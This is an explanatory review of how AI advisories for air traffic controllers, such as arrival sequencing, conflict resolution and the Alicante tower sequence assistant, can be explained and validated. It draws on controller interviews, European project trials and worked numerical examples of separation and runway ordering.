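# Explanations for machine decision support in air traffic control and how to validate them

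## Arrival sequencing, vectoring and machine recommendations

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and brings them to the runway in a workable order. Licensed controllers watch a radar display, decide which heading, speed or altitude each aircraft should fly, and tell its pilot, usually by radio. Software has helped them plan for more than two decades. Some programs propose a landing order, and research prototypes also propose the headings that keep aircraft apart. Such a proposal is called an advisory, and the controller may accept, change or reject it.

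The controller who accepts an advisory remains responsible for the result. Researchers have therefore tried to attach explanations to advisories, so that the controller has some basis for accepting or refusing them. They have also had to find ways to tell a good explanation from a merely convincing one. How to explain an advisory and how to judge the explanation both depend on the details of the controller's job.

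### One flight from cruise to runway

An airliner an hour away from a busy airport is under an en-route controller, who works in an area control centre and is responsible for aircraft while they cross one sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries. Controllers hand the flight to the next sector at a point and altitude agreed beforehand. The aircraft then descends into the terminal area, the airspace around the airport, where an approach controller merges streams of arrivals from several directions into a single line. A tower controller then clears the aircraft to land.

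Air traffic controllers work to a separation minimum, the least distance allowed between two aircraft. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) gives the en-route minimum taught to trainees at NATS, the main British air traffic control provider, as 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either distance is enough, so two aircraft may cross at the same point on the map if one is 1,000 feet higher. Closer to an airport, the horizontal minimum is often 3 nautical miles (5.6 km). The NATS course also teaches the stricter habit of leaving traffic in a state where separation will hold even if nobody issues another instruction.

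Wake turbulence lengthens some of the gaps between arriving aircraft. A wing that produces lift leaves a pair of vortices behind it, and a heavier aircraft leaves stronger ones. These can roll a light aircraft faster than its pilot can correct, whereas another heavy aircraft has enough inertia to withstand them. The gap therefore depends on which aircraft goes first, so the landing order affects how many aircraft a runway can take. Suppose, for illustration, that every gap is 90 seconds except that a light aircraft needs 150 seconds behind a heavy one. The order heavy, light, heavy, light then takes 390 seconds from first landing to last, while heavy, heavy, light, light takes 330. The second order saves a minute of runway time, but one light aircraft lands 90 seconds later than it would in the first.

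A single runway typically handles 40 to 50 aircraft an hour, or one every 72 to 90 seconds (Tielrooij, 2022, *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty*). When flights arrive faster than that, controllers have to delay some of them. The least disruptive way is to slow an aircraft down, if it has enough distance left to fly. To arrive one minute later, an aircraft with a ground speed of 450 knots must slow by about 21 knots if it has 150 nautical miles left, but by about 59 knots if it has only 50.

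Vectoring, or telling a pilot which heading to fly, can absorb the same minute by lengthening the path. A leg 30 degrees off the direct track, followed by a matching leg back, adds nearly 8 nautical miles over a 50-mile stretch. Holding, in which the aircraft flies a racetrack pattern, is coarser because one circuit usually takes about four minutes.

### What an arrival manager computes

An arrival manager is software that works out the landing order and the delay each flight must absorb. *Arrival Manager Implementation Guidelines and Lessons Learned* (Hasevoets and Conroy, 2010), from the European agency EUROCONTROL, describes the systems then in use. They took in flight plans, radar positions, wind, a performance model for each aircraft type, wake categories and airspace restrictions such as speed limits. A supervisor entered the landing rate and blocked out any period when the runway was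 closed.

The software picks up a flight about 150 to 200 nautical miles from touchdown and predicts when it would land if there were no other traffic. It then puts all the flights into one sequence, generally first come, first served, though a unit may choose to group wake categories or spread delay more evenly. Each flight receives a scheduled time, and the difference between that and its predicted time is its "time to lose" or "time to gain". If three flights would land at 12:00:00, 12:00:30 and 12:01:00 without other traffic, and the runway needs 90 seconds between landings, the second has one minute to lose and the third has two. The order can change until a flight crosses a set horizon, after which the program freezes its place.

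In the basic arrival managers that Hasevoets and Conroy describe, the controller sees "lose two minutes" and chooses the speed, vector or hold that will do it. Some systems also recommend a speed or a turn. The supervisor can swap aircraft in the sequence, while the sector controller remains in charge of the flights. Acceptance varied a good deal. Some units had built the arrival manager into their daily routine, and others left it running in the background. Hasevoets and Conroy quote a project leader at Avinor, the Norwegian provider, who said controllers want strictness when traffic builds up and "a flexible, mind-reading and dynamic tool" the rest of the time.

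The predicted times are also uncertain, which matters for anyone who has to explain a landing order. Tielrooij cites a standard deviation of 30 seconds for predictions by an aircraft's own flight computer 20 minutes before an arrival point, and of up to 15 minutes for a flight still on the ground. If errors are independent and normally distributed, two airborne flights due 80 seconds apart, each with the 30-second error, will arrive in the opposite order about 3 times in 100. If one of them has yet to take off and has the 15-minute error, this rises to about 46 times in 100. Because of this uncertainty, European units typically settle the sequence only 30 to 40 minutes before landing. Many flights into a large European airport depart from just beyond that range, so an earlier decision would have to include aircraft still at the gate.

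Researchers have nonetheless tried giving the advice earlier, in en-route airspace. *Validating Flow-Based Arrival Management for En Route Airspace* (Sekine, Iwata and colleagues, 2024) tested an arrival manager for en-route controllers handling traffic bound for Tokyo's Haneda airport. It recommends a change of runway when the predicted flow to one runway exceeds a limit, and a lower speed when the time gaps to the aircraft ahead fall below set thresholds. In simulations with rated controllers, the tool cut average flight time by up to 25.6 seconds and the number of instructions by up to 20 per cent at peak traffic. The drop in instructions suggests an easier job, though it measures mental effort only indirectly.

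### Detecting a conflict and proposing a solution

Keeping two crossing aircraft apart is a different problem from putting arrivals in order, and it starts with a short calculation. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance two aircraft will reach if both hold their course and speed. Let **r** be the position of aircraft B relative to aircraft A, and **v** the velocity of B relative to A. The time to the closest point and the distance at that moment are:

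t\* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²

d = |**r** + **v** t\*|

A negative t\* means the aircraft are already moving apart. If the two velocities are identical, **v** is zero and the distance never changes.

Suppose A flies east at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. B starts 40 nautical miles east and 40 south of A, at the same altitude, and flies north at 480 knots. In east and north coordinates, **r** = (40, −40) and **v** = (−8, 8). The product **r** · **v** is −640 and |**v**|² is 128, so t\* is 5 minutes. The distance d is zero, so the two aircraft meet unless one is given an instruction.

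If A turns right by 10 degrees, the relative velocity becomes roughly (−7.88, 9.39), and the aircraft are closest after 4.6 minutes, when they are about 4.9 nautical miles apart, just short of the 5-mile minimum. A 15-degree turn increases this distance to about 7.4 nautical miles, which leaves some room for wind and for the time A takes to turn, both of which the formulas ignore.

A conflict detection tool only warns that these two aircraft will meet in five minutes, and anyone can check that against the positions and speeds on the screen. Advice on a solution is harder to justify because many solutions work. In this geometry, turning A left by 15 degrees gives the same 7.4 nautical miles of separation as turning it right, except that A passes in front of B instead of behind it. The controller could also turn B, or climb either aircraft by 1,000 feet. The CPA shows that each of these is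 safe with respect to the other aircraft, but gives no reason to prefer one. A controller is likely to query the preference, which depends on something else, perhaps a third aircraft, the sector boundary, the extra distance flown or local custom.

### Where these aids stand in late 2026

Controllers routinely use tools that detect conflicts, but tools that advise them on separation are still mostly experimental. Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that operational tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do about them. The closest exception they found was ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that uses hand-written heuristics and was not yet in operation. Their claim is true of the en-route task they study, but some arrival managers have recommended speeds and turns for years.

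The most visible deployment of 2026 is in traffic planning. In June the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) awarded the company Air Space Intelligence a 12-year, $875 million contract, as Reuters reported in *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). One product is SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). The FAA's announcement, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), describes SMART as coordinating schedules and routes before aircraft depart, within a larger system meant to spot delays days, weeks or even months ahead. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" and says controllers remain responsible for separation. The company's earlier software has a similar role at Alaska Airlines. It offers route options to dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from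 the ground, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026).

SMART went into use over Washington on 21 September, and in November the FAA extended it to all 22 US en-route centres. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), citing Ars Technica, reports that 180 flights have been rerouted so far, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is three or four flights a day, and the count excludes recommendations that nobody took up. Pope notes in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (2026) that lawmakers had sought a pause in the Washington rollout. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, traces the congressional concerns to testing and oversight.

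Planning software and advice at the radar differ in who judges the recommendation and how much time that person has. A team of FAA specialists validates SMART's recommendations before passing them to local facilities, which may decline them. A controller with two converging aircraft has minutes to judge a recommendation, while also attending to several other flights. The two categories overlap somewhat, since SMART's designers also intend it to work out the best order of arrivals. But its first weeks of use provide evidence about rerouting flights, and very little about whether a controller can safely act on a recommended heading.

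### Explanation, transparency, plausibility and faithfulness

Here, an explanation is information given to the controller about why the system gave an advisory or why it did not give another. European regulators have their own definition of explainability. In the earlier example of the crossing aircraft, if the software advises A to turn right by 15 degrees, one explanation is "A left turn would bring A too close to aircraft C."

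Transparency is how much of the system's workings or reasoning the display shows, whether or not anyone understands it. A screen that listed every heading the software had considered, with a score for each, would be highly transparent but possibly useless to a busy controller. Tielrooij found a milder form of this problem in arrival planning. Three experiments tested displays that showed how uncertain the predicted landing times were. None found an advantage, and participants had trouble understanding the uncertainty as displayed.

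Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. The sentence about aircraft C is plausible because controllers themselves avoid turning one aircraft towards another. Conformance is how closely the advisory matches the solution the controller would have chosen. It is a property of the advisory and does not depend on the explanation.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what determined the system's output. Faithful explanations are easy to give for the Tokyo arrival manager because its speed advice follows from explicit thresholds. A message such as "slow down because the gaps ahead are below the limits" would name the actual cause, but it would not explain why the designers' method produced those limits.

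When software has learned from data, an explanation of its advice can be correct about the traffic but wrong about the software. Suppose a program is trained on recordings from a sector where controllers nearly always turned eastbound aircraft to the right, and it now advises a right turn for any eastbound aircraft in conflict. A second program uses the radar picture to generate an explanation, which says that aircraft C makes a left turn a mistake. This is true, so the controller has every reason to be satisfied. But if C is deleted from the input, the first program still advises a right turn. On a day when the danger lies to the right, it will advise a turn towards the danger, and the sensible explanations the controller has seen before will have given no warning of this. The explanation "Recorded controllers usually turned right here" would have been less persuasive but more useful, because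 it would have prompted the controller to check the traffic.

Reading an explanation takes time and attention, which adds to the controller's workload, the mental demand of the task. Researchers measure workload by asking controllers for ratings, observing their behaviour or recording physiological signals. A controller who must read an explanation while answering three other pilots has a higher workload than one who reads it in a quiet sector. The traffic also keeps moving while the controller reads. In the crossing example, the 15-degree turn gives 7.4 nautical miles of separation if the controller issues it at once and 5.9 after a minute's delay. After about 97 seconds, the turn no longer achieves the 5-mile minimum.

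## What controllers say they need explained: interviews and workshops

A controller with a conflict on the screen has little time to read, so an explanation has to be worth the time it takes. Researchers who built explanations for controllers mostly assumed they would be worth reading, and only asked controllers to try the finished display. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) started from the question in their title, *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (ATCO is the usual abbreviation for a licensed controller). Two European projects, TAPAS and CODA, also collected controllers' opinions while developing prototypes. The answers overlap a good deal. Controllers wanted little explanation while handling traffic, and some wanted much more in training or after a shift.

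### Eight controllers and one imagined advisory

Fennedy and colleagues recruited eight licensed controllers, three of them instructors, from four nations, with an average of 7.8 years' experience. Only three held an en-route rating. The other five worked in approach control, two of them in towers as well. In individual video sessions of two to three and a half hours, the controllers discussed the explanations they had received in training and then considered a single scenario, in which an AI system detects a conflict in a busy sector at peak traffic and proposes to vector one aircraft and change the altitude of another. Their answers therefore concern conflict resolution in general and don't specifically address landing orders.

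The researchers presented eleven reasons why a controller might want an explanation, in a different random order each time. They adapted the list from a general framework for designing explainable software, whose original examples included house prices and diabetes risk. For each reason, they asked whether the controller would accept the advisory, whether an explanation was necessary, and what it should contain. The answers for nine of the eleven follow.

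| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on the decision | 8 of 8 |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Learning new strategies from the system | 6 |
| Seeing why two similar conflicts got different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advisory | 4 |
| Modifying the advisory slightly | 4 |
| Weighing its effect on another sector | 4 |
| Doubting an unfamiliar system | 1, plus 2 on demand |
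| Agreeing with the advisory | 0, plus 1 on demand |

The other two situations were checking that an advisory is safe and noticing a possible bias, such as a system that keeps dealing with the higher aircraft first. Controllers felt strongly about both. One controller wanted to know whether the higher aircraft came first because it was faster. Another wanted to be able to tell a calculated risk from a mistake.

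### Reports, supervisors and safety

In the top two rows of the table, the controller has to explain something to somebody else. The wording of the questions also made a yes likely, because Fennedy and colleagues described the report as a record of the action and its rationale, and the conversation with the supervisor as explaining why the advisory was the safest option.

The controllers partly wanted help giving their own account. Two insisted that the report should give their point of view. One hoped the system could cite the relevant regulations, and another thought it could supply the wording when a controller was too shaken to do so. Two liked the idea that "AI could write it in a way that protects me". Such a report has a different purpose from an explanation of the advisory, and the two could conflict. For example, a protective report on the program that learned to turn eastbound aircraft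 right would attribute the turn to the traffic, whereas a faithful one would attribute it to the habit in the program's training data.

The controllers then ranked the eleven reasons by importance to their work. Safety came first, with a median rank of 1.5, followed by doubts about trust at 3.25 and effects on other sectors at 3.5. Reports (9.25) and supervisors (9.5) came last, and one controller considered them a matter for managers. This ranking need not contradict the table, because the two exercises measured different things. A controller can consider paperwork unimportant but still need an explanation to do it, and safety can matter most when there is no time to read an explanation.

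The ranking itself is weak evidence. Fennedy and colleagues applied a Friedman test, which checks whether people rank a set of items in a consistent order, and obtained p = .098. If the controllers had no shared order, differences at least this large would appear about one time in ten. The test statistic, 16.05 for eight people and eleven items, converts to a coefficient of agreement of 0.20, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). That corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.09 between any two controllers' rankings.

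### When the controller doubts, agrees or disagrees

Five of the eight saw no need for an explanation when they doubted the system, although designers often offer explanations to build trust. One of the five said that distrust is a bias, and that a distrustful controller will be sceptical of whatever the system adds. Another said they would need a more detailed explanation to be convinced. Most of the eight would have rejected the advisory anyway and relied on their own judgement.

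This position is reasonable because the explanation comes from the same software as the advisory, so someone who doubts one has grounds to doubt the other. The exception is an explanation that the controller can check independently. A controller can check "This turn takes A behind B with 7.4 nautical miles to spare" against the positions and speeds on the radar, but can't do the same with "the model scored this option highest". Fennedy and colleagues still recommend explanations to build trust, particularly in training and early use. Their counts provide little support for this in live work, where only one controller wanted an explanation to become comfortable with the system.

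All eight controllers would accept an advisory that matched their own assessment, and seven needed no explanation for it. Skipping the explanation saves time, but a controller who usually agreed with the program that favored right turns would have no reason to open an explanation, even one that showed this tendency.

The controllers were divided on what to do when they disagreed with an advisory. More of them would reject it than accept it, and half wanted to know the reasons for it. One said an explanation could completely change their decision, because the system might have detected something they had missed. Another said they would not reconsider an advisory once they had rejected it. Which of them is right depends on how often the controller is wrong in such disagreements. If the software has taken account of a third aircraft that the controller overlooked, a message naming that aircraft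 could prevent an accident, but if the controller is nearly always right, reading the message wastes time at a bad moment. The interviews could not settle this because they used an imagined conflict, with no actual traffic for the controller or the software to be wrong about.

### Keywords now, playback later

The controllers asked for very little explanation during live work. One suggested a "Why?" button to bring up a short text or highlight the relevant traffic on the radar. Another wanted one click to show what would happen if they accepted the system's advice. They wanted to be able to switch explanations off. One said keywords would be enough and the English didn't need to be perfect. One preferred text or pictures to speech, which is easy to mishear. After the shift they wanted much more, including radar playback and snapshots of the traffic at chosen moments.

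The keyword message they had in mind would read roughly that aircraft A on one heading is clear of aircraft B on another. Like a CPA calculation, this shows that the advisory is safe but gives no reason to turn A rather than B. Fennedy and colleagues themselves recommend contrastive explanations, which give the reason the system chose one option over another, and it's hard to see how a few keywords could always do that.

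They also recommend a dialogue in which the controller can ask follow-up questions, perhaps through a conversational program. They point out that six of the eight controllers already used tools such as ChatGPT privately. The controllers' memories of training are a better argument for dialogue. Their instructors would pause the simulator, point at the radar and talk, and trainees could stop the exercise to ask questions. Controllers can't pause live traffic, so a dialogue seems better suited to training and debriefing.

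The same memories suggest that it would be difficult to make software explain itself as a controller would. Three of the eight remarked that each trainer explains the same scenario differently. One compared the problem to explaining how to walk, since an expert no longer remembers what a beginner finds hard. If a designer copies one instructor's explanation, another instructor may disagree with it.

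### Time-critical work and planning work

Time pressure is the obvious reason controllers want so little explanation during live work. The TAPAS project partly tests this, because it tried AI support both for controllers at the radar and for planners working a day ahead. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes three-day simulations of each task with operational staff from ENAIRE, the Spanish air traffic control provider.

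The planners' job was to find sectors where expected traffic exceeded capacity and relieve them by delaying flights on the ground or limiting their altitude. A program that had learned by trial and reward chose the delays. Its reasoning could not be read directly, so the researchers trained a simpler model, a decision tree, to imitate its choices and give arguments for and against each delay. Such a tree explains the program's choices only as far as it imitates them accurately.

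The planners considered these explanations appropriate but too detailed. They said they wouldn't consult the step-by-step calculation in operation, though it might be useful in training or when certifying the system. They preferred to see what a solution would achieve, such as the delay it saved and the number of flights it affected, and to be able to trace this down to individual flights. They were also willing to let the software act by itself with few explanations, provided that it worked. They already trusted CASA, a EUROCONTROL program that allocates delays automatically, because it resolves the overloads, even though it is a black box to them.

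The planners had far more time than a controller at the radar, so time pressure can't be the whole reason for wanting few explanations. Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues (2023) suggest another reason in *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work*. They reviewed 48 articles in depth and found that developers need information about a model's internal workings, while users need information about its results and behaviour. Users' needs also vary with urgency and with how much attention they can spare. The Spanish planners fit this pattern well, because they were users and the researchers had shown them some of what a developer would want.

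The controllers in TAPAS worked en-route traffic in two sectors over Madrid, above about 34,500 feet. Their tool predicted conflicts up to ten minutes ahead and listed the aircraft involved, the time and separation at the closest point of approach, and a ranking of possible instructions. The controllers understood it quickly, and most said more information wouldn't necessarily have improved their understanding. They wanted the tool to show one solution by default instead of a ranking, with the others available on request. They also wanted to know when an aircraft should return to its planned route. The researchers first put the tool on a second screen, then moved it onto the radar display, which the controllers much preferred because they could keep their eyes on the traffic.

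Valle and colleagues conclude that explanations belong mainly in training, and that a record of good solutions matters more in live conflict resolution. Showing the effect of a solution before the user decides also seemed more valuable to them than explaining it. The conclusion about training is plausible, and the TAPAS users said the same. The conclusion about live work goes further than the trial supports, because the conflict tool had no separate component for explaining its choices. It displayed the facts of the conflict and the options, which is transparency in the sense used here. The controllers were satisfied, which shows that they could work with that display, but they had no explanation to compare it with.

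### Assistance that arrives when workload rises

Controllers' spare attention changes from minute to minute, and the CODA project tried to build an assistant that adapts to it. CODA takes over routine en-route tasks when it predicts the controller will need help. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) describe three modes in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. In the first, the assistant only informs the controller. In the second, it proposes to take a task and waits for approval. In the third, it takes the task itself, and the controller has a short time to veto. The design leaves conflicts and separation to the controller in every mode.

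The rule for changing mode is simple enough to write down. The assistant rates traffic, task load and the controller's need for support as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and as predicted for the near future. It obtains the third rating from physiological and behavioural signals, when they are reliable. Each score is a weighted average,

S = w₁ × (current level) + w₂ × (predicted level), with w₁ + w₂ = 1.

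With equal weights, traffic that is medium now and will soon be high scores 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode once it has stayed past a threshold for a set time. The third mode also requires a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

As with the Tokyo arrival manager, explicit thresholds make it easy to give a faithful explanation. But a message such as "predicted traffic high" explains only why the assistant made the offer when it did, and gives the controller no reason to believe it will do the task well.

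Timing is also a problem, because help that responds to workload, along with its explanation, tends to arrive when the controller is busiest. The CODA team held three workshops in Toulouse between November 2023 and October 2024, with eight expert en-route instructors in all and a few students. The early design gave the controller five seconds to veto a transfer in the third mode. The instructors in the last workshop said this was much too short and suggested 10 or preferably 15 seconds. They also wanted about five minutes' notice of mode changes, because a change affects how they plan their traffic. That notice would also let them read the reasons before their workload peaks.

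The instructors complained that they couldn't see what the assistant was doing, but also that nobody wants to lose time checking it. They did not ask for richer explanations. For fatigue, the single word "FATIGUE" was enough, with the details available if they wanted them. Veyrié and colleagues responded with a simple layered explanation, in which a brief notice appears automatically and more detail is available on request. The notice covers what changed, which flight it affects, why now, what will happen next and what the controller can do about it.

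An earlier CODA session with three former controllers had produced similar advice. *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, by Marsman, Lingam and colleagues, reports that the three warned against flooding the controller with notifications or interfering with the controller's plan. The resulting design strategies include making the assistant able to explain its actions, to improve trust. Marsman and colleagues support that strategy with earlier research on trust, and it is not among the main points they report from the controllers.

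The project's final evaluation tested an assistant of this kind in a simulation with four controllers in Madrid in March 2025. In *Human-Machine Performance Envelope*, Bonelli (2025) reports better vigilance and awareness of the traffic, less stress and fatigue, and fewer conflicts at peak times. Mental workload did not change significantly, which Bonelli attributes to the controllers still learning the system and having to monitor the aircraft the AI was handling. An earlier summary by CODA itself lists workload among the improvements, but Bonelli is more cautious and gives a reason, so it seems safer to assume the assistant did not reduce workload in this trial.

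For technical reasons, the evaluated prototype handed over whole flights instead of the routine tasks discussed in the workshops. The controllers could open an explanation of why the assistant had become active. Bonelli names efficient explanation as one of three factors that make teamwork with such an assistant effective, but presents no results comparing the assistant with and without explanations. The evaluation therefore can't show how much of the benefit, if any, came from the explanations.

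### How far stated preferences can be trusted

Eight people are too few to support percentages. Even if Fennedy and colleagues had drawn their controllers at random, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share of between about a quarter and nine-tenths of all controllers, and eight out of eight with a share as low as 63 per cent. They recruited online, so the uncertainty is greater. Veyrié and colleagues acknowledge that their instructors may be more familiar with advanced automation, or more open to it, than most European controllers. The reasons people gave are probably more dependable than the counts, because one controller is enough to show that someone might ignore an explanation out of distrust.

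Controllers also can't easily predict how useful an explanation will be before they have used one. The eight controllers were imagining a system that did not exist, with no pilots calling and no aircraft moving closer together. They were free to be curious about its reasons, but they could also have dismissed an explanation that might have helped them at work. The CODA instructors had a prototype, but they reviewed it in a meeting. The MAHALO and ARTIMATION experiments are closer to the job because controllers in both resolved simulated conflicts with different displays.

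The TAPAS simulations suggest that what controllers do may differ from what they say they would do. In the interviews, most controllers who imagined disagreeing with an advisory said they would reject it, often because they trusted their own skill. The Madrid controllers, who were handling simulated traffic, tended to accept instructions they disagreed with as long as these solved the conflict. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different people using different systems. But if controllers under pressure do accept more than they expect to, they may also misjudge when they can do without an explanation.

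## Explaining a runway sequence: the assistant at Alicante tower

The controllers in the interviews asked for a few words of explanation during live work and the detail after the shift. HAIKU, a European research project on AI assistants in aviation, built something close to that for the tower at Alicante in Spain, where landings and take-offs share a single runway. Its Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) proposes an order for aircraft to use the runway, with a short text explaining each proposal. This task is narrower than the conflict resolution discussed in the interviews. Much of it is judging whether a departure can go before the next arrival. If the gap turns out too small, the arriving crew has to go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away for another attempt.

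ISA is still a prototype. Controllers have worked with it in a simulator, but Alicante has not put it into operation.

### From radar track to runway order

*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes the design. A learned model predicts when each arrival will land, an optimiser turns the predictions into a runway sequence, and fixed rules generate the text.

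The landing-time model uses an aircraft's characteristics, position and speed to predict how many seconds remain until it lands. It uses XGBoost, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Each landing direction has its own model. Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij (2026) report in *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* that the training data came from about 1,000 hours of simulator sessions, with roughly 10,000 landings. They warn that a model trained on simulated flights may predict badly in real operations, for example in unusual winds or for military aircraft with odd speed profiles.

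The optimiser combines these predictions with pushback and taxi times, assigned take-off times, wake categories and the time gap required between flights. It looks for the order in which the last flight uses the runway as early as possible. In outline, it chooses a runway time tᵢ for every flight i so as to

minimise T = max tᵢ

subject to tᵢ ≥ rᵢ for every flight i,

and tⱼ ≥ tᵢ + sᵢⱼ whenever i goes before j.

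Here rᵢ is the earliest time flight i can use the runway, and sᵢⱼ is the gap that flight j needs behind flight i. The real program has further constraints, which HAIKU based on advice from Alicante's controllers.

The rules then compare the results of successive calculations and fill in standard phrases. Because they copy the optimiser's output, the text will normally match the order on the screen, but it can still be wrong about the traffic. If the model's predicted time for an arrival is 40 seconds too early, the error passes into the order and then into the text, so the controller sees no mismatch between them.

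### Four levels of detail

Venditti and colleagues organised the text using construal level theory, the psychological theory that people think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete detail. An earlier adaptation for military command systems had six levels of detail, from a ten-second summary to a file that takes over an hour to read. HAIKU dropped the two most detailed levels for the tower and shortened the reading times.

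| Level | Reading time | Content | How the controller reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 seconds | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Mouse click, before or during the shift |
| 2 | Under 10 seconds | The proposed order and the main reason for a change | Strip display, with more text on hovering |
| 3 | Under 1 minute | The data and steps that led to the change | Click on the aircraft's sequence number |
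| 4 | 1 to 5 minutes | A log of every change in the session | Timeline, after the shift |

The strips are electronic labels, one per flight, that tower controllers use to track traffic. At 40 landings and take-offs an hour, reading level 2 can take 10 of the 90 seconds between one flight and the next, and reading level 3 can take up to 60. Venditti and colleagues therefore expect controllers to rely on level 2 at busy times and to open the other levels when traffic is light.

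The psychological theory seems to contribute less to this arrangement than its place in the title suggests. It implies that a controller thinking about an aircraft one minute away will want concrete detail, but ISA offers its shortest text at that point. The levels instead follow the time available for reading, which is a good reason to have them.

### What the expected time leaves unexplained

Level 2 explains an aircraft's place in the order by showing the phrase "Expected time to use the runway" and a clock time. Venditti and colleagues considered several wordings and picked this one as the simplest and most concise. The time helps because a controller can compare it with their own estimate, and a large difference means that one of the two is wrong.

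However, the phrase only restates the result if a controller wants to know why an aircraft is third. The same calculation produces both the time and the order, so a controller who reads that the third aircraft will use the runway at 12:04 learns when its turn is, but not why it is third. By the definition used here, the phrase is closer to transparency than to explanation.

A few more words would improve it. If each flight goes as early as its place in the sequence allows, its time depends either on when it can reach the runway or on the gap it needs behind a particular aircraft ahead. From "12:04, 75 seconds behind BAW412", the controller can see which of these applies, and the program could take this from the finished schedule. To see why BAW412 goes first, the controller still needs a comparison with another order.

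### Why the heavy aircraft lands last

Suppose that three arrivals are about 20 minutes from the runway. One is a heavy aircraft, H, and the others are medium, M1 and M2. Counting in seconds from the moment H could land, M1 could land at 20 and M2 at 40. A medium needs 150 seconds behind a heavy, and every other pair needs 75. These figures are illustrative and are not Alicante's. There are six possible orders:

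| Order | Landing times (seconds) | Last landing |
|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, H | 20, 95, 170 | 170 |
| M2, M1, H | 40, 115, 190 | 190 |
| H, M1, M2 | 0, 150, 225 | 225 |
| H, M2, M1 | 0, 150, 225 | 225 |
| M1, H, M2 | 20, 95, 245 | 245 |
| M2, H, M1 | 40, 115, 265 | 265 |

An optimiser with ISA's objective would choose M1, M2, H. A controller used to first come, first served would probably ask why H is last when it could have been first, a question that calls for a contrastive explanation.

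If H lands first, the gaps add up to 150 + 75 = 225 seconds. If H lands last, no medium follows a heavy, so the gaps add up to 75 + 75 = 150 seconds, which saves 75. But the runway then stands empty until M1 arrives at 20 seconds, so the net saving is 75 − 20 = 55 seconds. H lands 170 seconds later than it could have, while M1 and M2 each land 130 seconds earlier than they would behind H. The total delay for the three aircraft falls from 315 seconds to 225.

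On the screen, this could read: "H last: runway free 55 s sooner than with H first, because no medium follows a heavy. H loses 2 min 50 s." Most people could read that in under ten seconds. It also gives the controller grounds to refuse the sequence. If H is short of fuel or has already spent half an hour in a hold, 55 seconds of runway time is too small a gain to justify making it wait again.

ISA doesn't give this kind of information. The HAIKU team reviewed the design against 95 human-factors requirements and said that showing trade-offs would be too taxing for a controller during operations. The team suggested adding counterfactuals (what would have happened with another order) at level 4, which controllers read after the shift. But ISA's early requirements limited its suggestions to the next three aircraft at most, and showing one benefit and one drawback seems manageable for three aircraft.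 The team may well be right about longer queues, because the number of possible comparisons grows very quickly.

A false explanation of the same order might be "H lands last to protect M1 and M2 from its wake." Any controller would find this plausible, because the wake rules do enter the calculation and the order does keep the medium aircraft from following a heavy. But the 150-second gap protects them just as well when H lands first, so both orders are safe and the optimiser chose between them on runway time alone. Changing the inputs and rerunning the calculation, a test that researchers have also applied to learned vectoring programs, reveals the mistake. If both mediums arrive 60 seconds later, the sequence ends at 230 seconds with H last and still ends at 225 with H first. The optimiser now puts H first, although its wake is just as strong.

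The difference matters when the controller has a reason to change the order. A controller who believed the false version would think it risky to let H land first, and might leave it at the back of the queue despite a fuel problem, when according to the true version moving it would add 55 seconds of delay.

### When the order changes between two runs

ISA receives new positions every second and recalculates the sequence, so the order can change without any action by the controller. In an example from Stroeve and colleagues, a Ryanair flight is due to land, then KLM321 to take off, then BAW412 to land. BAW412 is approaching too fast, which leaves too small a gap for KLM321's departure and could force BAW412 to go around and KLM321 to abort its take-off. ISA moves BAW412 to second place and KLM321 to third. The slot numbers blink, a magenta box and an arrow mark the change, and the text reads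 "BAW412 approaching too fast".

This is a better explanation than the clock time because it gives the traffic change that disrupted the old order. It doesn't explain why the order should change, though. The controller could instead keep the order and tell BAW412 to slow down, an alternative Stroeve and colleagues mention. To choose between the two, the controller would want to know how many seconds short the gap is and how long KLM321 will have to wait. In the earlier design paper, the texts for two aircraft that swapped places gave only their new times and each other's callsigns, without a cause.

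Aircraft can also change places in the sequence because of another aircraft. In the example of the three arrivals, if the next run adds another medium, M3, which can land at 240 seconds, keeping H third with M3 behind it would end the sequence at 170 + 150 = 320 seconds, and moving H behind M3 would end it at 315. The best order is H, M1, M2, M3, which ends at 300, so H jumps from last place to first. Putting H last had avoided the long gap behind it only because no other aircraft followed. A controller won't find the reason for the change by examining H, M1 and M2, because nothing about them has changed, so the explanation has to name M3.

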